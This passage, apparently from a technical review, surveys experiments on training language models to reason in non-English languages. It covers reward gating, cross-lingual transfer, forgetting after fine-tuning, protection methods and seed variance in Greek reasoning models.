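| Correct, reasoning in Arabic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, reasoning in English | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, reasoning in Arabic | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, reasoning in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the added bonus, a wrong answer in good Arabic receives a reward of 0.3. On a problem that the model can't solve, responses differ in reward only because of their language, so training pushes the model to write Arabic whether or not the mathematics makes sense. Wrong answers accounted for 63.1% of all the positive reward in the recorded training responses. Gating the bonus so that only correct answers receive it reduces this share to zero.

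Li and colleagues trained for 200 steps with the added bonus, then switched to the gated one until step 1,000. Late in training, 43.8% of responses were both correct and in the requested language, compared with 20.5% in the earlier phase.

This shows that the added bonus wasted reward on wrong answers, but not that it produced a worse model. On the 70 test problems, the model from the end of the first phase scored 83.4% within 16 tries and the final model scored 81.7%, a difference of only about one problem. The two phases also differed in length, batch size and the limit on response length, so the test scores aren't enough to determine which bonus is better.

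Gating the language bonus on correctness can lead training to favour English when the model is much less accurate in the requested language. For example, a model asked to reason in Arabic might solve a type of problem 20% of the time in Arabic and 50% of the time in English. If the bonus is added regardless of correctness, the average reward is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44$ for Arabic and $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ for English, so training favours Arabic. If the bonus is gated, the average reward for Arabic falls to 0.2, while English stays at 0.35. The gated bonus favours the requested language only if the model succeeds in it more than 70% as often as in English.

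That condition was probably easy to meet in this experiment, because SFT had already made the model reason in the requested language nearly all the time, leaving few English responses for training to reinforce. A gated bonus of this size might not be enough for a language in which a model reasons much worse than in English.

These results come from one training run per version and one model family, and only the 4B model went through reinforcement learning. Fourteen of the test problems also appeared in the reinforcement-learning data. Excluding them lowered the final model's result from 81.7% to 78.2%, but the SFT model, which had never trained on that data, dropped by nearly as much. The gap between 15.4% and 81.7% is far too large for either problem to explain.

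### Eleven training languages and nine models

A much larger experiment suggests that reasoning in languages other than English usually hurts performance less than the Ukrainian run implied. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Of the six Qwen3 models, three were base models and three had already been post-trained. The researchers trained each model separately on each of the eleven MGSM languages, including English, and once on all eleven together.

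The researchers trained the models on 62 kinds of puzzle from the Multilingual Reasoning Gym, which generates problems automatically in areas such as arithmetic, logic and games. Because the problems were generated, the researchers could match the difficulty to each model and language. When a model got more than 70% of its recent attempts at a puzzle right, the next problems became harder. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 8 responses to each of 64 prompts per step and no KL penalty.

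A correct answer earned 1 point, plus up to half a point for the required format and half a point for the reasoning language. Wrong answers earned nothing, so the language bonus again depended on a correct answer. Some runs rewarded reasoning in English, and others rewarded reasoning in the language of the prompt.

This kind of reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. Dobler and colleagues therefore rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only where the starting model used that language in at least 2.5% of its traces. This ruled out many combinations of model and language, and only Chinese qualified for most of the post-trained Qwen3 models. Where they applied the reward, the models reasoned in the training language 94.9% of the time.

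Rewarding English reasoning gave better results on average across all the tests, but only by 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. Some combinations of model, language and reward did much worse. For example, Gemma 3 1B lost accuracy on easy mathematics when it was trained on Swahili with a reward for reasoning in Swahili, but improved on the same problems when the reward was for reasoning in English.

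Training in one language usually raised scores in the others too. Averaged over the nine models, Spanish training raised scores on the French versions of the puzzles by 24.6 points, almost as much as the 25.6 points from French training. Scores also rose in Italian, Korean and Portuguese, which were not in the training data. Swahili benefited less from training in other languages. Its scores rose by 32.2 points with Swahili training, 20.5 with Telugu, the next best choice, and 17.3 with English.

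### When training in Swahili damages English

These averages hide some severe losses, and the worst of them were in English. Dobler and colleagues also tested the models on nine kinds of puzzle about English words, such as counting letters, sorting words and decoding a simple cipher. None of these puzzles had been in the training data. The instructions came in each of the test languages, but the words to work on were English. For the post-trained Qwen3-4B, with a reward for English reasoning, scores changed by these numbers of points:

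| Training language | Instructions in English | Instructions in Chinese | Instructions in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.2 | +3.1 | +2.2 |
| Thai | +5.1 | +8.6 | +4.7 |
| Bengali | −5.4 | +6.2 | +11.1 |
| Telugu | −13.6 | −10.9 | +7.6 |
| Swahili | −19.2 | −14.8 | +6.6 |
| All eleven | +4.5 | +6.1 | – |

A fall of 19.2 points is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test problems, given 25 problems of each kind and 8 responses to each problem. Dobler and colleagues trained each version once, so a different random seed might give a different figure. But they found the same pattern for Swahili and Telugu in the other post-trained Qwen3 models.

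After the Swahili run, the model did worse on unfamiliar puzzles about English words, but not on English tasks in general. Its scores on the training puzzles rose by 3.5 points in English, and its scores on easy English mathematics barely changed. The reward had favoured reasoning in English, so a switch to Swahili is unlikely to explain the decline. Dobler and colleagues don't identify the cause.

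Scores on difficult mathematics fell more widely. On the three harder levels of PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics test, Qwen3-4B's average over 18 languages fell by 4.2 points after training on English puzzles, 22.6 after German and 25.5 after Swahili. Training on all eleven languages was little better than training on German or Swahili, with a loss of 22.4 points. The losses were often largest on the English versions of the problems, where scores fell by 37.8 points after Swahili training and 35.4 after German, perhaps partly because the model's English scores were higher to begin with.

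English was among the abilities that declined after this training in another language, which complicates the idea that a model's other languages are the fragile part. The results also show that GRPO does not always preserve earlier abilities as well as it did in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who did not test for losses across languages. Dobler and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty might have reduced the damage, but would probably have reduced the gains too.

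The damage depended heavily on what the model had learned before. Each model was tested on difficult mathematics in its training language. Averaged over the eleven single-language runs, the post-trained Qwen3-4B lost 15.7 points and ended at 22.1%, while the base version gained 14.1 points and ended at 17.5%. The post-trained model seems to have lost part of the skill its developers had added, whereas the base model had little to lose. Li and colleagues proposed the same explanation for the accuracy that their Qwen3 model lost after SFT.

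Easier tests would not have revealed this decline. On a combination of MGSM and the easiest level of PolyMath, the same models scored 1.0 point higher after post-training than before.

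## What the languages and size of the training data change

In Dobler and colleagues' experiments, the same training improved a base model on difficult mathematics but made its post-trained version worse. Similarly, supervised fine-tuning experiments that start from a base model mostly find that training improves performance in other languages, even when most of the data is English. Severe losses mostly occur in models that were already good at the task.

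### One more language alongside English

*English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the base versions of five models: Qwen 3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. It trained each model on 22 mixtures of languages for each of two tasks, 220 runs in all. The first task was school mathematics, with 10,000 worked solutions per language for training and MGSM as the test. The second was API calling, in which the model reads a request and writes a command for a software tool. A command counts as correct only if the name and every argument are exactly right.

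Every language in a mixture contributed translations of the same examples, so adding a language never displaced any English. The simplest comparison is between training on English alone and training on English plus Spanish, Japanese, Bengali or Swahili:

| Language of the test | Comparisons won by the two-language model | Median gain in API calling (points) | Median gain in mathematics (points) |
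|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 87.5% | 9.27 | 8.4 |
| A language in neither training set | 74.38% | 3.38 | 1.6 |
| English | 75.0% | 0.88 | 3.4 |

The middle row shows that data in one language can help with another, as Spanish data does with Bengali. The gains are small, however, since the 1.6-point gain in mathematics amounts to four MGSM questions.

The win rate is also less certain than the paper's 95% confidence interval of 67.1% to 80.5% suggests. Five models, two tasks and four added languages make 40 two-language models. Each was tested in four further languages, and the two-language models won 119 of the 160 comparisons. But all of these comparisons use the same ten English-only models, so a single poor one could account for up to 16 of the wins.

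More training could explain part of the gain. Each update used 512 examples, so 10,000 English solutions provide about 20 updates per epoch and fewer than 120 over the maximum of six epochs. Adding a second language doubles that. Dhaliwal and colleagues considered six epochs enough for every model to stop improving and kept the best checkpoint from each run. A fairer test would add reworded English problems to the English-only set, so that both models train for the same number of updates.

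Larger mixtures continued to help, mainly in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, the low-resource languages in the test. Scores in Spanish and Japanese levelled off but didn't fall. The researchers estimated the effect of the number of languages, $L$, with a regression over all the results, which also accounted for whether the training data included the test language. Going from one language to the maximum of ten predicts a gain of

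$$0.053 \times \left(\sqrt{10/10} - \sqrt{1/10}\right) \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 points. Including the test language itself is worth 8.9 points.

The pattern was similar in both model families, although Qwen scored about 26 points higher than Gemma after adjusting for size and the other factors. The only clear decline was in the smallest Qwen model, whose API-calling scores rose until the mixture had four or five languages and then fell, perhaps because a model that small has too little capacity.

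A mixture of many languages could often replace data in the test language. For the largest model of each family, the researchers compared nine-language mixtures that left out the test language with two-language mixtures that included it. In Spanish and Japanese, the nine-language models did at least as well in every case, allowing for chance. Even leaving out English caused no detectable loss. In the low-resource languages, the nine-language models matched the two-language models in only 62.5% of cases, so training data in those languages still helped.

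Neither task is a good test of language adherence, since the mathematics answers are numbers and the tool and parameter names stayed in English.

### Where a few hundred examples are enough

Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, also started from base models but varied the amount of data in each language. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Aya 23, Cohere's multilingual model family. Each training set had 10,000 English examples and between 0 and 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. Portuguese, Korean and Arabic appeared only in the tests.

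For mathematics, these were the MGSM scores after training on English alone and after adding 400 examples in each of the four languages:

| Language | Aya 7B, English only | Aya 7B, with 400 | Llama 8B, English only | Llama 8B, with 400 | Aya 35B, English only | Aya 35B, with 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 51% | 58% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Spanish | 42% | 52% | 19% | 49% | 68% | 71% |
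| French | 24% | 47% | 16% | 49% | 66% | 65% |
| Japanese | 7% | 25% | 5% | 23% | 54% | 58% |
| Chinese | 19% | 29% | 17% | 48% | 56% | 64% |
| Portuguese (not in training) | 34% | 46% | 20% | 52% | 67% | 74% |
| Korean (not in training) | 25% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 50% | 53% |
| Arabic (not in training) | 1% | 10% | 2% | 6% | 60% | 64% |

Llama's Spanish score had already reached 50% with 100 Spanish examples. A hundred worked solutions are probably too few to teach a model arithmetic in Spanish. More likely, Llama could already do much of it, and the examples taught it to use that ability or to write its answers in a form the scoring program could read. Its Portuguese score improved just as much without any Portuguese examples.

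The largest model did almost as well without the extra languages. For the smaller Aya model, mathematics scores kept improving up to 5,000 examples per language, where they reached 35% in Japanese and 46% in Chinese. Summarization and general instruction following levelled off at about 400 examples per language. Languages missing from the training data usually improved too, but the gap between them and the included languages stayed about the same.

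Transfer was weakest between writing systems. The researchers trained the smaller Aya model on English with either Spanish and French or Japanese and Chinese. For summaries and general instructions, the languages in Latin script did about equally well with either mixture, while the others needed data in a non-Latin script. In Japanese, for example, 5,000 examples each of Spanish and French raised the score for summaries only from 0.33 to 0.34, while the same amount of Japanese and Chinese raised it from 0.32 to 0.38. (The measure, ROUGE-L, compares word sequences with a reference summary and runs from 0 to 1.)

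Shimabucoro and colleagues conclude that mathematics differs from other tasks and may need only Latin-script data. Averaged over all the languages, the mixture with Japanese and Chinese data did about as well as the one with Spanish and French. But the score on Japanese mathematics was 32% with the first mixture and only 22% with the second, a benefit from closer data that can't be seen in the average.

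These figures vary widely from run to run. Aya 35B solved 67% of the Spanish problems after training with 2,000 examples per language and 44% after training with 5,000. That change is far too large to be explained by the choice of 250 questions, so differences of a few points between single runs mean little. Mixing all three tasks made the smaller model's mathematics scores even less stable, though the larger model handled the mixture well.

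*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) had earlier reported more encouraging results on transfer. It kept the training set at 3,200 conversations and replaced some of the English ones with other languages. Two or three languages were enough to make Llama 2 7B, again a base model, helpful in many others. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, however, its answers were in the right language but mostly nonsense. Learning to answer in the right language evidently takes much less data than learning to answer usefully.

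The rule of two or three languages did not fit Llama 3.1 8B well in the later experiments. After training with 5,000 examples in each of the four languages, its score on general instructions in Portuguese rose from 2.70 to 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, where any answer in the wrong language got 1. In Korean, its score rose only from 1.54 to 1.98.

### What a gain over a base model leaves open

These results are consistent with the large losses in CapTrack. Suppose a base model solves 20% of Thai problems, English fine-tuning raises that to 35%, and adding Japanese raises it to 40%. Another version of the model, already trained in many languages, solves 60%, but fine-tuning on the same English data lowers that to 45%. English-only training has then helped the first version and badly damaged the second. Adding Japanese might still be better than using English alone for both.

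Base models are poor at following instructions in any language, so almost any training teaches them something useful. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that fine-tuning in nearly any language improved performance in all the others, and in their regression the base models scored 11 points lower than the fine-tuned ones. Shimabucoro and colleagues compared fine-tuned models only with one another, so their results show which training mixture works best but not whether English-only training reduced the base model's abilities.

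English data can still do harm when a model starts from a higher level. Li and colleagues' English-only copy of Qwen3, for example, began looping more in Chinese and Russian. Adding languages does not always help either. *CroCo* (2026) found that SFT on translated data lowered the scores of two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, in nearly every language tested. The largest drop, 11.3 points, was in Italian, after training on all the languages together. DPO on pairs of responses never lowered either model's scores by more than 1.3 points. The paper attributes this difference to the training methods: SFT teaches the model to copy clumsy translations, while DPO only teaches it which response is better, so the clumsiness does less damage.

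### Model size against the amount of data

Liu and Niehues measured losses in models that could already translate. They used two sizes of M2M-124, a model built only for translation, along with the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B. Their smaller dataset had 117,000 sentence pairs that matched English with Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese. The larger one had 54 million pairs that matched English with Javanese, Malay or Tagalog.

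Larger models forgot less, and larger datasets caused more forgetting. The amount of data relative to model size ranged from about one sentence pair for every three parameters (the smallest model, with 175 million parameters, on the large dataset) to one for every 60,000 (a model with 7 billion, on the small dataset). After training on the large dataset, M2M-124 could hardly translate in some directions, scoring close to zero on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation.

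The two datasets also differ in language and quality, so Liu and Niehues repeated the experiment with samples of the large one. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, little changed. At 120,000, forgetting began, especially when the model had to translate into a language missing from the new data, and at 1.2 million it was severe. This supports the idea that quantity matters, but a larger dataset also means more updates to the weights. The experiment doesn't show whether training on many different sentences does more harm than making many passes over a few, and the researchers don't offer a practical threshold for developers.

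A model's gain in translation poorly predicts its losses on other tasks. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, training on Amharic raised translation scores by 25.9 points and lowered the average on general tests by 6.3. Training on Arabic raised translation scores by only 8.5 points but lowered the general average by 8.1. German translation improved slightly in these experiments, although the training data contained no German.

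Llama 3 did not follow the pattern of size and quantity. Even the small dataset damaged its translations between languages that had been paired only with English in training, such as Czech and German. Liu and Niehues first wrote the training instructions in English, then repeated the run with each instruction in the target language. The table below reports COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

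| Llama 3 8B | Before training | Instructions in English | Instructions in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions (COMET) | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| New combinations of trained languages (COMET) | 63.8 | 57.2 | 70.9 |
| New combinations, output in the right language | 85.1% | 22.1% | 82.0% |

The same sentences could therefore cause a clear loss or a clear gain, depending on the language of the instruction. Most of the loss was language confusion, and the model had evidently kept its ability to translate between these languages. This fix is easy and caused no loss in the directions the model had trained on.

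The format of the instruction mattered too. M2M-124 uses a special token for each language instead of instructions in words. When Liu and Niehues trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B with such tokens, its average COMET score for translation into languages missing from the data fell from 64.0 to 60.9. With ordinary instructions, it rose to 65.3. BLEU fell in both cases, from 8.0 to 5.2 with tokens and to 6.8 with instructions, so ordinary instructions reduced the damage but may not have prevented it entirely.

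LoRA did not clearly reduce forgetting. Qwen 2.5 7B forgot roughly as much with rank-8 adapters throughout the network as with full fine-tuning, and Llama's loss in the table occurred with LoRA. In CapTrack, however, lower ranks led to less forgetting. Liu and Niehues suggest that LoRA helps when the new task is very different from what the model already does, but translation isn't such a task for these models.

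They had more success with an extra loss that pulls a model's internal representations of a sentence and its translation closer together. In the smallest M2M-124, ordinary training had lowered the score for new combinations of languages from 60.5 to 53.0, and the extra loss turned that drop into a gain of more than 10 points. It couldn't restore translation into languages whose tokens were missing from the new data.

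### Multilingual data that damaged English

Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing both kinds of starting model with the same data. They began with two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. One was a base model that they had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of English instructions. The other was the Instruct version that the model's own developer had released. They then trained all four on MultiAlpaca, which extends Alpaca to eleven other languages. The table shows average scores out of 100:

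| Starting model | English, before | English, after | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, tuned on Alpaca | 34.3 | 37.1 | 23.8 | 33.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 44.9 | 33.2 | 26.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on Alpaca | 24.7 | 26.5 | 39.7 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 37.2 | 17.8 | 40.5 | 30.1 |

The Alpaca models improved in English and in the other languages. Both Instruct models became much worse in English, and Llama Instruct also became worse in the other languages. Its relative loss was larger in English (52%) than in the other languages (26%), and its IFEval score fell from 73.5 to 18.2.

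Including a language in the training data did not prevent its score from falling. MultiAlpaca contains Thai and Spanish, yet Llama Instruct's F1 on XQuAD fell from 59.4 to 9.2 in Thai and from 85.2 to 65.7 in Spanish. In Hindi, which MultiAlpaca does not include, it fell from 71.5 to 24.1.

Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between the two rounds of instructions. They measured the match by converting samples from each dataset into numerical representations of meaning that don't depend much on language, then comparing the averages. The similarity was 0.924 between Alpaca and MultiAlpaca, but 0.746 between Mistral Instruct's responses and MultiAlpaca. The models' internal activations on English prompts also shifted much more in the mismatched cases.

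The Instruct models may also have lost more because they had more ability to begin with. That can't be the whole explanation, because they finished below the Alpaca models in English. But every mismatched case in these results started from a developer's Instruct model, while every matched case started from a model the researchers had tuned themselves. Training an Alpaca model on a mismatched multilingual dataset would separate the two explanations. A second dataset, translated from the OpenOrca collection, produced the same split in English but has the same limitation.

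Some of the scores are hard to trust. Llama tuned on Alpaca got 23.1% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would get about 25%. Llama Instruct started at 34.0% but reached 60.3% in a later experiment, which suggests that something about the format had lowered its starting score.

The results for the reverse order, with MultiAlpaca first and Alpaca second, are also strange. The researchers report that the English phase badly damaged Llama's ability in other languages, but most of the weakness was present before that phase began. Llama averaged only 15.7 on two reading tests and one summary test after the multilingual phase, and 13.4 after the English phase. In the usual order, it finished with 45.6 on the same tests.

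### Replay and frozen layers

Aggarwal and colleagues then tried to protect the Instruct models with replay and layer freezing. In one kind of replay, the model answered English versions of the MultiAlpaca prompts before the training, and the researchers added these answers to the training data as an extra 5% or 10%. In another, the extra 10% used the original English answers. For layer freezing, they kept one of three sets of layers fixed: ten chosen at random, the ten that had changed most when the developer turned the base model into the Instruct one, or half of the layers, chosen by Spectrum, a method that looks for weights with a strong signal relative to noise.

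| Method | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages | Llama, English | Llama, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before multilingual training | 44.9 | 26.2 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| No protection | 33.2 | 30.2 | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| Replay, own answers, 5% | 39.4 | 29.8 | 23.6 | 34.8 |
| Replay, own answers, 10% | 39.4 | 27.4 | 17.3 | 20.4 |
| Replay, original answers, 10% | 40.4 | 27.6 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
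| Freezing ten random layers | 33.6 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 28.7 |
| Freezing the ten most changed | 29.4 | 26.3 | 30.6 | 32.0 |
| Freezing with Spectrum | 36.3 | 23.7 | 32.9 | 26.1 |
| LoRA | 34.1 | 32.1 | 14.2 | 7.5 |

Replay with the original English answers preserved English best in both models. In Llama it also raised the average in other languages from 30.1 to 35.9, although all the added text was English. A lack of training text in those languages is therefore unlikely to fully explain Llama's losses. A more general ability, such as following a prompt, may have deteriorated in every language.

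No method brought Llama back to its starting scores. The researchers advise testing a model in other languages before deciding whether it needs multilingual training. The results are also erratic. Raising the share of Llama's own answers from 5% to 10% cut its average score in other languages from 34.8 to 20.4, for no obvious reason. LoRA gave Mistral its best result in other languages but nearly wiped out Llama's performance in them. With the OpenOrca translations, LoRA preserved Mistral's English best, while replay with the original answers left it slightly worse than no protection did. CapTrack's test of replay also gave mixed results.

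Choosing which layers to restore by what they do may work better than choosing them by how much they changed. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) continued the pretraining of the base version of Gemma 3 4B on text in 32 languages. Its average score on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, fell from 69.9% to 60.2%, even though all the languages in that average were in the new text. Restoring six middle layers to their original weights raised the average to 66.1%.

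They also trained a separate model for each of five language families, using a fifth as much text for each. These models averaged 69.6% on the reading test, so they had hardly forgotten anything. Freezing the same six layers during training raised the average to 71.1%, slightly above the base model. But on related languages that weren't in the training text, the models with frozen layers still scored below the base model.

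Restoring those six middle layers did not help translation. In the model trained on all 32 languages, it lowered the translation score by 3.5 points, while restoring six layers near the end of the network lowered it by 18.5 and barely affected reading. Ahuja and Blevins found that restoring an earlier group of layers after training slightly improved translation, but freezing that group during training slightly lowered the average for the separate models, from 44.1 to 43.1. A developer would therefore have to decide which ability to protect before choosing the layers.

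## Three model families fine-tuned to reason in Greek

Training a model in another language doesn't always weaken it much. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Ayoub Kirouane and Christos Petrocheilos of the Athens company Sophea AI taught four models to reason in Greek. No model's average score on general tests fell by more than 3.2 points in either Greek or English. They also trained one model three times, changing only the random seed. Most of the experiments described so far did not include this check, and its result makes the smaller differences in those experiments harder to trust.

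### The models, the corpus and the tests

The four models come from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and two generations of NVIDIA's Nemotron, NemotronH-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. All are mixture-of-experts models with 21 to 36 billion parameters, and they use about 4 billion of these for each token. Their developers had already post-trained all four.

The main corpus has 118,092 examples. Of these, 59,107 contain a question, a Greek reasoning trace and an answer. The other 58,985 are instructions and conversations without a trace, including 5,211 English examples as replay. The team reused these 58,985 from an earlier Greek model.

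Most of the reasoning questions are translations from public English datasets. The researchers had commercial models solve most of the problems from scratch in Greek and kept a reasoning trace only if its final answer matched the known one. They didn't translate existing solutions, because translated reasoning tends to read like a tidy summary.

They trained with LoRA at rank 32 for one epoch, placing adapters on every third mixture-of-experts layer. The learning rate was 0.0002, 20 times the highest rate in Thede and colleagues' LoRA experiments, so a low learning rate is unlikely to explain the small losses.

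The researchers tested reasoning and general ability separately. The main reasoning test has 5,156 Greek questions: 1,345 in mathematics, 3,267 in common sense and 544 in logic. Some experiments used a smaller test of 1,000 questions in the same subjects. A trace counted as Greek if at least 90% of its letters, excluding code and formulas, were Greek. For general ability, the researchers used nine Greek and five English tests and compared the probabilities a model gave the possible answers. The model writes nothing in these tests, so language confusion can't lower its score.

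### One recipe, three seeds

The seed sets the initial values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the training examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained Qwen on the reasoning half of the corpus with three seeds and got these results on the 1,000-question test:

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Responses without the requested answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
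| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the team had measured by comparing single runs. Those included the effects of five new versions of the corpus, which the team had spent weeks building to improve accuracy. Testing added no randomness, because the models always chose the most probable next token.

How many runs would a reliable comparison need? If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference between two recipes, the number of seeds needed for each recipe is

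$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. For the largest difference between two single runs, 6.3 points, this gives

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{3.24 \times 4.4}{6.3}\right)^2 \approx 10.2$$

or 11 seeds per recipe. A difference of 3.2 points would need about 40. The team could afford neither.

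Even these figures are rough, because three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. For the same 6.3-point difference, the formula gives 3 seeds at the lower end of that interval and more than 400 at the upper end.

If a standard deviation of 4.4 points were typical, two single runs would have to differ by about 12 points to be statistically significant ($1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 4.4$). For one run against a fixed starting model, the threshold would be about 9 points, because only one of the two scores varies with the seed. Llama's multilingual loss after SFT in CapTrack, about 23.5 points from a starting score of 80%, would be well above that threshold, while its loss after DPO, about 7 points, would be below it. But CapTrack averaged over two Llama models and used much lower learning rates, which probably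 both reduce the variation, so the DPO loss may still be real.

Changing the seed affected the language of the reasoning much less than the accuracy. All three models reasoned in Greek at rates close to 100%, and their median trace length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The rate of Greek reasoning had little room to vary, but the stable trace length suggests that a single run can be good evidence about some behaviours, though not about accuracy.

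Kirouane and Petrocheilos wonder whether mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to the seed. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) offers a possible reason: rarely used experts get few and inconsistent updates, so their final weights depend heavily on chance. Its evidence is mixed, though, and models without experts can also vary widely between seeds. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 2 with three different seeds led to no loss of accuracy, an 11% loss and a complete collapse. The researchers had deliberately made 40% of the training labels wrong, so this was an extreme case.

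Runs with similar scores can also differ in their answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five random seeds. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, barely changed, but pairs of runs disagreed on about 5% of the answers on average. Counting forgotten answers one by one, as *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* did, would therefore include some changes that another seed would not reproduce.

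Test scores also vary because models sample their words at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on competition tests of 30 or 40 problems. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Li and colleagues ran each problem 16 times, which largely deals with this variation but not with variation between training runs.

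With the Greek recipe, six Qwen models trained only on the reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that also went through a second phase with the conversations averaged 66.7. A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance ($p = 0.0008$). But the runs used different versions of the corpus, and comparing only runs that used the same version left too few to settle whether the second phase lowers scores ($p = 0.125$).

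### What changed and what was forgotten

Before training, the models never reasoned in Greek on the 1,000 Greek test questions. Their traces were mostly English, with some Greek mixed in. The four released models, which used a later version of the recipe, reasoned in Greek on 97.4% to 98.1% of the Greek questions and in English on all or nearly all of the English ones. These figures measure only which alphabet the traces used. One person labelled about 150 traces per condition for language switches, but nobody read the rest to see whether a Greek speaker could follow the reasoning.

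The reasoning also became much shorter in some models. On the 1,000-question test, Qwen's median reasoning length fell from 1,010 words to 150 after training on reasoning alone, with the same accuracy. Shorter reasoning doesn't always use fewer tokens, because Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English. The released Qwen model used a third as many tokens as its starting model, but gpt-oss used 1.6 times as many as before.

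The table shows general ability before and after training. MMLU, which tests knowledge, is also part of the averages.

| Model | Greek average | English average | Greek MMLU | English MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 75.7 → 75.6 | 85.1 → 85.2 | 76.9 → 76.2 | 83.9 → 82.6 |
| gpt-oss | 61.2 → 58.0 | 75.7 → 76.7 | 55.5 → 45.4 | 70.8 → 65.8 |
| NemotronH | 48.6 → 52.4 | 78.4 → 76.4 | 43.2 → 40.8 | 69.9 → 60.5 |
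| Nemotron 3.5 | 57.5 → 59.2 | 82.0 → 80.9 | 51.3 → 49.6 | 75.8 → 69.7 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the models forgot almost nothing. That fits Qwen well, but the other three models show clear declines in knowledge. These are hard to see in the averages because gains on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and Winogrande, offset much of the loss on MMLU. Both Nemotron models lost more on the English MMLU than on the Greek one, which makes this another case where English was not better preserved.

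The first gpt-oss version lost 7.3 points on the Greek average and 7.7 on the English average. The team then retrained it on the same data plus about 2% of examples that gave only an answer in the requested form. This recovered more than half of the Greek loss and all of the English loss. The model's download page, KIEFERSA's *Sophea OSS v1*, attributes the remaining Greek loss to answer format rather than lost knowledge. But the general tests don't require a written answer, and the largest remaining loss is on Greek MMLU, so gpt-oss may well have lost some knowledge.

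Format clearly affected the reasoning test, where the models had to write their answers. The released Qwen model scored 73.7, down from 80.6, and left out the requested answer line on 24% of questions. Among responses that included the line, its mathematics score was 95.8, compared with 96.0 before training. This comparison may overstate the released model's ability, because it could have left out the line more often on hard problems. All four released models scored lower than their starting models in mathematics, common sense and logic. Random variation between seeds probably can't explain this pattern alone.

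An earlier loss of 3 points in common sense had appeared in all twelve models the team had trained by then. When the team asked 300 of the same questions again and requested only a letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Another apparent loss came from the choice of questions. One model had scored 17.5 points lower in Greek than in English. On identical questions with the same answer language, changing the language of the reasoning made a difference of 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

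Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that LoRA is known to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, and the English replay may have helped too. They didn't test either explanation separately. They also tested only Greek and English, both of which were in the training data, so the results don't show whether the models kept their ability in French or Hindi.

### The language lock

In the first version of the recipe, nearly all the reasoning traces were in Greek. The resulting Qwen model still reasoned in English when the question was in English, but when a Greek question came with an instruction to reason in English, the model followed it in 0 of 1,000 cases. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call this a language lock.

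The starting model had been hard to steer towards Greek. It never reasoned in Greek when told to, and 72% of its traces under that instruction were in English. It always followed an instruction to reason in English, which was close to its usual behaviour. The first recipe therefore replaced a strong preference for English on Greek questions with an even stronger preference for Greek.

To make the reasoning language less fixed, the team retrained the models on matched pairs. Each pair had a Greek problem with Greek reasoning and the English original with English reasoning. The team removed reasoning traces that drifted into the other language. The table shows how often the released models then followed an instruction to use a different language from the question's.

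| Released model | Reasoned in English when told to (Greek question) | Reasoned in Greek when told to (English question) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 44.8% | 83.7% |
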